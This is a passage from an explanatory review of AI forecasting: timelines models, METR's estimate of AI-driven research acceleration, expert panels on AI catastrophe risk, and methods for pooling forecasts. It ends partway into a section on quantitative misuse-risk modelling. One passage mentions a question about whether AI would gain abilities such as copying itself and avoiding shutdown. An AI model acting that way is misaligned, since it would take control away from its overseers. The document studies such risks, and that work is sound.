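The anchors use data from different sources. METR tests AI systems on tasks, the uplift figures come from surveys and an experiment, and revenue comes from customers. The anchors can also be wrong for different reasons. For example, employees may overrate their own productivity without affecting sales. If one anchor had put the milestone in 2028 and another in 2045, at least one finishing line would have been badly wrong. The anchors' agreement is some evidence that none of the finishing lines is badly wrong.

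But all three anchors rely on the same model to turn a level of ability into a date. Suppose they place the automated coder 20, 22 and 24 ECI points above today's best system. At 15 points a year, the dates are 16, 18 and 19 months away. If progress is twice as fast, they are 8, 9 and 10 months away. The anchors agree closely in both cases, so their agreement can't show which pace is right.

The same person also chose the parameters for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. All three anchors also draw on the same few years of progress, much of it at Anthropic. One impressive system can move several inputs at once. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo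 cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon also went into the trend.

If the anchors' errors had a correlation of 0.6, like those of the COVID-19 case forecasts, the three anchors would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent methods. Nobody can measure the real correlation without outcomes. The anchors' agreement seems to justify slightly more confidence in the estimated endpoint, but not in the estimated pace of progress.

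### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo also counted a fourth estimate that pointed to a similar date. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They graded the pace of actual progress against the scenario's many dated predictions. A grade of 100% means progress is on schedule, and 50% means it is half as fast.

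In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in, and in August the project put it at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied one in early 2028.

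The grade depends on the averaging method. In February, the authors' preferred methods, which first average within each category of prediction, gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August they dropped some of the older predictions. Uplift was far behind schedule, partly because they had lowered their estimate of its level at the start of the scenario. The largest miss was public attention to AI, and they later wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it.

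This is a useful record, and few AI forecasters have published anything so easy to check. But it isn't a proper score, because the scenario describes a single path without probabilities. The authors also graded themselves. Stretching the scenario's calendar assumes that real progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace even when the scenario accelerates. The estimate also isn't independent of the anchors, since the same people wrote the scenario and they graded uplift, among other things.

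Most other forecasts of the period erred in the opposite direction. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found nearly all too slow, including Todd's own extrapolation of the trend to the end of 2026.

### Medians that moved both ways

*AI 2027* used 2027 because its authors considered it the most likely single year, but their medians were later. A forecaster can think one year more likely than any other and still put most of the probability after it. Progress slower than the scenario was therefore not necessarily slower than its authors expected.

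AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two main authors' past median forecasts for when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
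| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved these medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo also moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's faster revised trend and strong results from new systems.

A forecaster who uses new evidence well should be expected to revise in both directions, though critics sometimes treat such changes as a sign of unreliability. A forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. By that standard, Lifland's record before 2025 looks worse than the later reversals, because he moved his forecast to an earlier date four times in a row, by 28 years in total. Lifland explains that he at first discounted short timelines because he assumed that people drawn to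 AI safety are biased towards them.

The list also shows that forecasters influence each other, so their combined forecasts provide less information than independent ones would. Lifland's 2021 median matched a published estimate by Holden Karnofsky, and Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument that Lifland was developing with Nikola Jurkovic.

### Allowing for unknown errors

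Any model can have mistakes its makers have not found. The timelines model published with *AI 2027* had given December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Lifland distrusted it enough to set his median at 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He again set his forecast later than the new model's, but by a smaller margin, because the authors had tested the new model more thoroughly.

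Halstead's adjustment resembles a linear pool with an extra, unnamed member. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. A pool gives the same figures if the model gets 80% of the weight and an unknown alternative, with chances of 20% and 40% by those dates, gets the other 20%.

Both authors treated unknown errors as a reason to expect later dates. This is partly reasonable because an automated coder can't arrive before today but could be delayed by decades. But a model can also predict dates that are too late, and three months later the authors had reason to think theirs did.

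### The November update

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the underlying trend in benchmark scores had sped up 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other forecasters can't reanalyse it.

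Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The anchors had agreed on a date, but their agreement could not test the strength of the feedback in the underlying model, which had apparently underestimated it.

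The team then made new forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
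| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if research feedback takes off | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November | February 2027 |

All the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. In August, Kokotajlo's model gave a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The authors also estimate that the speedup implied by METR's report is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

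The last row of the table uses the same idea as the influenza method that selects simulated epidemics matching the data so far. Hospitals count admissions, whereas the 1.7x combines an uncertain measurement with a guess about its cause. Filtering at 1.7 ignores that uncertainty. Someone who fully believed the earlier 4% would need evidence 24 times more likely under the faster pace than under a slower one to reach even odds. Someone who already doubted the model would need less. Requiring the runs to also match a speedup of 1.2x in May moves the date later, because runs that match both tend to accelerate less steeply.

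### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters have reacted too strongly. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as a cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

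Tadepalli also doubts the reported productivity gains. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. But even a sevenfold speedup would imply, in Greenblatt's model, that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to avoid losing its newest models and going back to GPT-5.2, the median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3x for each researcher and 1.10x to 1.12x for overall progress, though they leave out any help GPT-5.2 already provided.

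If the effects of extra compute and AI's help multiply, they give a speedup of about 1.4x. This is less than METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, but it matches the one that includes all developers. Forecasts of future progress depend on which of the two is causing the acceleration. Better AI should increase the acceleration if AI is the cause, but if extra compute is the cause, progress will keep speeding up only as long as companies can keep adding compute faster than before.

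The forecasts for AI that outperforms experts in every field also depend on an assumption about how quickly a superhuman AI researcher could master other work. METR studied progress in AI research, which provides little evidence about this. People with long timelines often expect delays at this stage because AI companies may have to collect data from other fields. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

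In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and argues that much of what METR found should not have surprised anyone.

### Rival forecasts and longer timelines

Forecasters outside the project have often expected slower progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-authored the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors expected. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Its main evidence was that AI systems could now often complete very large software projects whose results are easy to check.

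Ege Erdil, among the best-known defenders of long timelines, has argued that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as researchers, and that much valuable work requires abilities that are harder to automate than coding. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports on a November debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

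Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less when they answer the same question. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. Both probabilities refer to the same event, so one can average them, and an equally weighted linear pool gives a little over 35%. One can't average a median for full automation with a median for an automated coder, because they refer to different events.

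### Mismatched milestones

Forecasts called "AI timelines" refer to very different events. For example, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

| Forecaster and date | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Median November 2027 |
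| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | | About 20% before 2029 |
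| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | | Median 2040 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | No slowdown | One in three within a year |

Averaging Kokotajlo's 2027 with Erdil's 2040 would give about 2034, which is neither forecaster's median for either event. Comparing the two dates first requires estimating how long full automation takes after the automated coder arrives, and the forecasters disagree about that too.

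Two forecasters with the same beliefs can report different probabilities if only one of them assumes a condition. Suppose both think there is a 40% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and that the chance of an automated coder by 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one. If one gives the forecast without a slowdown and the other gives the overall chance, the first will report 60% and the second will report 44% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%).

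The AI Futures Project had this problem internally. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. In August they agreed to forecast only what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible. Differences from their earlier medians may therefore reflect this change in assumptions as well as changes in their views.

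Even one person's forecasts can be about different events. The list of Kokotajlo's past medians includes a 2020 forecast of when humanity would pass a "point of no return" and a 2023 forecast of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Either could happen well before or after AI matches top experts at virtually everything, so his medians may have shifted partly because the question changed.

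## Expert panels on AI catastrophe

Timeline models estimate when AI will become highly capable, but not the probability that it will then cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a tested model of that step, so researchers ask panels for their judgment, much as climate scientists did for the ice sheets. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised three of the best-documented panels.

### The 2022 tournament

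The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in past tournaments. The rest were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear weapons or disease. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations.

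The table gives each group's median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
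| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants who argued for low figures stressed that people in remote places would be hard to kill and that humans would resist strongly. Those who argued for high figures cited engineered pathogens and other weapons, and the possibility that an AI system would need to succeed only once.

Different timelines explain only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Most of it comes from disagreement about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do once it arrived. In a follow-up survey, the institute also asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine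 times without the condition.

Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if they were carefully weighing evidence, but less puzzling if they were seeking support for views they already held. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future, where they would soon learn if they were wrong. This group also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

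The experts were not a random sample of their fields. In the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major threat. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who learned about AI risk from the same people and papers may share errors, like climate models that share code.

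The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than the choice of panelists. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% if they were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million if they were asked for odds and given examples of rare events. One of the institute's researchers expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who knew more about the topics or about probability, but this was not tested in the tournament.

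### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a simple version in which the organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to two teams and scores each team on how closely it predicts the other's median. If the teams cannot collude and have no easier way to guess, their best strategy is to look for the right answer, because they expect the other team to do the same.

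Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true risk is 5%, but a common misconception leads most participants to say 0.5%. Someone who predicts a median of 0.5% will score better than someone who predicts 5%. The three researchers advise caution with such measures and would trust them only where they have been shown to improve forecasts.

The tournament's best reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters form a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with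 each other's views.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
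|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For each of the four results, the experts gave the outcome two to four times as much probability. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models contributed to all four, so the evidence still favours the experts, but by much less.

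Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating how fast it would progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters had in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology.

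Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extrapolation of the trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one more accurate than five in six. The median may have beaten a forecast of no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. As in the COVID-19 hubs, combining forecasts was safer than relying on one forecaster.

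### Weighting forecasters by their record

These results offer a test of weighting experts by their record, as Cooke's method did for the ice-sheet panel. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

The effect on a weighted average follows from a simple identity:

weighted average = plain average + covariance of weights and estimates ÷ average weight

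The covariance is positive if people with larger weights tend to give higher estimates, and zero if weights and estimates have no linear relationship. With a correlation near zero, weighting by accuracy barely changes the average. The panel's record supports neither the worried nor the unworried participants.

The choice of track record used for weighting can still change the estimate. Weights based only on the four AI results would favour the experts as a group and raise the estimate, while weights based on reciprocal scores would lower it. As with the ice sheets, nobody can check whether skill at either task carries over to forecasting AI catastrophe. The near-zero correlation is also weak evidence that no relationship exists, since the participants differed little in accuracy and only a few of the questions concerned AI. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

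### Concerned experts and skeptics

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read and debated for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end of its study, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

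The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

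An example from the project shows how little one answer can change a forecast. A skeptic starts at 1% and considers a warning sign that has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the skeptic moves to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, to 0.41%. This is an informative question by the project's standards, yet the skeptic stays far below 20% even if the warning sign appears. The two sides also cared about different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems that actually sought power.

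The concerned group and the skeptics both expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

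Skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. Both groups said they would change their estimates substantially if their peers did, so a later shift by many panelists at once might reflect only a few independent judgments.

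### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

For a single yes-or-no event, the linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. With equal weights, 20% and 0.12% give 10.1%. Another common rule first converts each probability p to odds:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The odds are 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.0012 for the skeptics. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The two rules' results differ sixfold because they depend on different features of the estimates.

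| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% and 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes when the skeptics cut their estimate tenfold. Supporters of the geometric mean see this as a flaw, because the difference between 1 in 800 and 1 in 8,000 can reflect real knowledge. If forecasters are all making noisy estimates of the same risk and tend to be wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of percentage points, the geometric mean cancels more of the noise. *Dissolving AI Risk* considers the geometric mean of odds a sound default for AI risk but accepts that there is a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean.

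The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether forecasters update before or after pooling. Suppose new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by four. The geometric mean rises to 6.5% either way. The arithmetic mean is 25% if the groups update first and 31% if they pool first. However, the concerned group would have thought this evidence more likely beforehand, so that group's forecast should gain weight in the average. With that reweighting, the arithmetic mean is 31% in either order.

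The collaboration traced the disagreement between the two groups to different pictures of the world, so the arithmetic mean (the linear pool) seems more suitable than the geometric mean for combining their figures, as it is for epidemic models that represent rival hypotheses. Someone who gives each group's picture an even chance of being right should put the risk at 10.1%. The geometric mean would be too low for that person, and a single forecast of 0% would make it zero. Within each group, the disagreement may be closer to noise, and the two figures are already group medians.

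Equal weights are harder to justify. The institute chose 11 people from each side because they disagreed, so an even split reflects its recruitment rather than the balance of expert opinion. Someone who gives the concerned group a 10% chance of being right gets a pooled figure of 2.1%, and someone who gives it 90% gets 18%. For most choices of weight, the pooled figure is close to that weight multiplied by the concerned group's 20% estimate.

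### A standing panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began monthly surveys in June 2025 and will run through 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Experts from different fields gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between fields, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Balancing the panel by profession is therefore unlikely to change its forecasts much.

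*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) combined the experts' distributions and found that 49% of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between individual experts. These two parts make up the variance of the linear pool. A quantile average would discard most of the disagreement, and its standard deviation would be about 70% of the pool's if the experts' distributions have similar shapes. Asking only one expert would also hide about half of the uncertainty.

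Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

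The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Including it makes the experts' forecast 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The two milestones differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of decades.

These dates also make the tournament's 2022 extinction estimates look outdated. The superforecasters' follow-up medians were 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. A forecaster who held both views could have put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%. If that chance is now 60% and the 1% estimate still holds, the overall risk must be at least 0.6%. The calculation is rough, because the surveys defined AGI differently and had different participants.

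### A share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most widely quoted results came from a question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave it of happening.

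A predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, more than twice the expert's probability. Some respondents probably answered with a probability anyway, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer.

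After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now describes the figures, 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, as shares of panelists. The institute had asked about votes because it could score them in 2030 even if people still disagreed about whether progress had been rapid. Critics also objected that respondents could not reject all three scenarios, and that even the slow one assumed considerable progress, including household robots that load dishwashers. The institute replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match.

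### Forecasts that have since resolved

In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In September,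 OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The median forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30% and 0.04 for 81%. These scores don't reflect the timing, which was the larger surprise. If an expert gave the breakthrough the same chance each year until it happened, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies only about an 8% chance by November 2026, and even 81% implies only about 14%. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have put even less of the probability in the first two years.

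In the spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters also forecast the longest software task that any AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed and with nearly eight months of the year left, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

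A simple trend would have produced a higher forecast. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR had found for the 50% horizon, it would grow from 1.5 hours to almost 6 by the end of December. The experts' median implied that it would double about every 216 days. The panel was again more cautious than the trend, which had also been hard to beat in the tournament.

Superforecasters have been revising their views faster than experts. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will change society by 2040, the average rating rose over nine months by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, counting only people who answered both times. LEAP's repeated questions reveal such changes, which a single survey cannot.

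### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these estimates in policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that number, and they consider three possible justifications.

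Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, so forecasters can't count similar past events, as car insurers do. Nor does anyone have a theory of technological progress and governance comparable to the one astronomers use to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters can rely on personal judgment, but their answers range too widely to be useful. In the tournament, a quarter of AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it near zero.

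Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that past accuracy cannot show who is good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both always know the true probability of an event. F reports that probability, but G never reports less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that F is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

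Their calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, which makes a small difference in skill hard to distinguish from luck. If they forecast the same events, as the teams in a forecast hub do, only about 100,000 forecasts are needed under the logarithmic score and otherwise the same assumptions. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. A large project could collect that many. The results would show who judges rare events well in general, but not whether that skill extends to AI.

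Narayanan and Kapoor think combining forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because forecasters may share the same biases. People who think AI could be dangerous are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. If anything, the two would trust superforecasters over AI experts, although the experts had the better record on the four AI results in the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a good record is evidence of skill, and Narayanan co-authored the LEAP report.

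Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims easier to compare than words like "negligible" do. Changes in the numbers are also informative. If a major AI-enabled cyberattack raised one person's estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand and another's only from 10% to 10.2%, the second person had evidently expected such an attack.

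Hickman also points to the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This example is better evidence that people can forecast wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute, than that they can forecast extinction.

Her reply is stronger where it concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations. They favour policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of justification. A reader of their essay added that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

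Some decisions may not need a precise risk estimate. When superforecasters and experts in the tournament were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI. They agreed on a priority while disagreeing about the size of the problem, as happened with the rules for reopening workplaces in the COVID-19 pilot. They might not agree on something as costly as halting AI development.

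Another reader pointed out that a probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, which is the problem scenario projections are meant to solve. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the chance of an impact might be low, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Expectations about prevention also affected estimates in the 2023 collaboration, where three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

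## Quantitative models of AI misuse

Causal models of misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, break the risk into parts that people can estimate separately, such as how many criminals attempt an attack and how often they succeed. Anyone who disagrees with the total can then look for the part they dispute. By contrast, a panelist can put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% without saying how it would happen.

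### Multiplying the parts of an attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that SaferAI, a research organisation, has applied mainly to cyberattacks. The team first chooses a scenario, which specifies the type of attacker, target and attack. The expected harm per year is then

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

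An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplying these estimates gives an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds.

The team estimates each factor for a world without AI, using incident reports and other past data. It then asks experts how the factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. To make "ability" concrete, the experts suppose that a particular task from a hacking test is the hardest one the system can solve. They answer alone, then discuss and revise their answers. Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them.

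The table shows the arithmetic with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $59.4 million | 3.0 |

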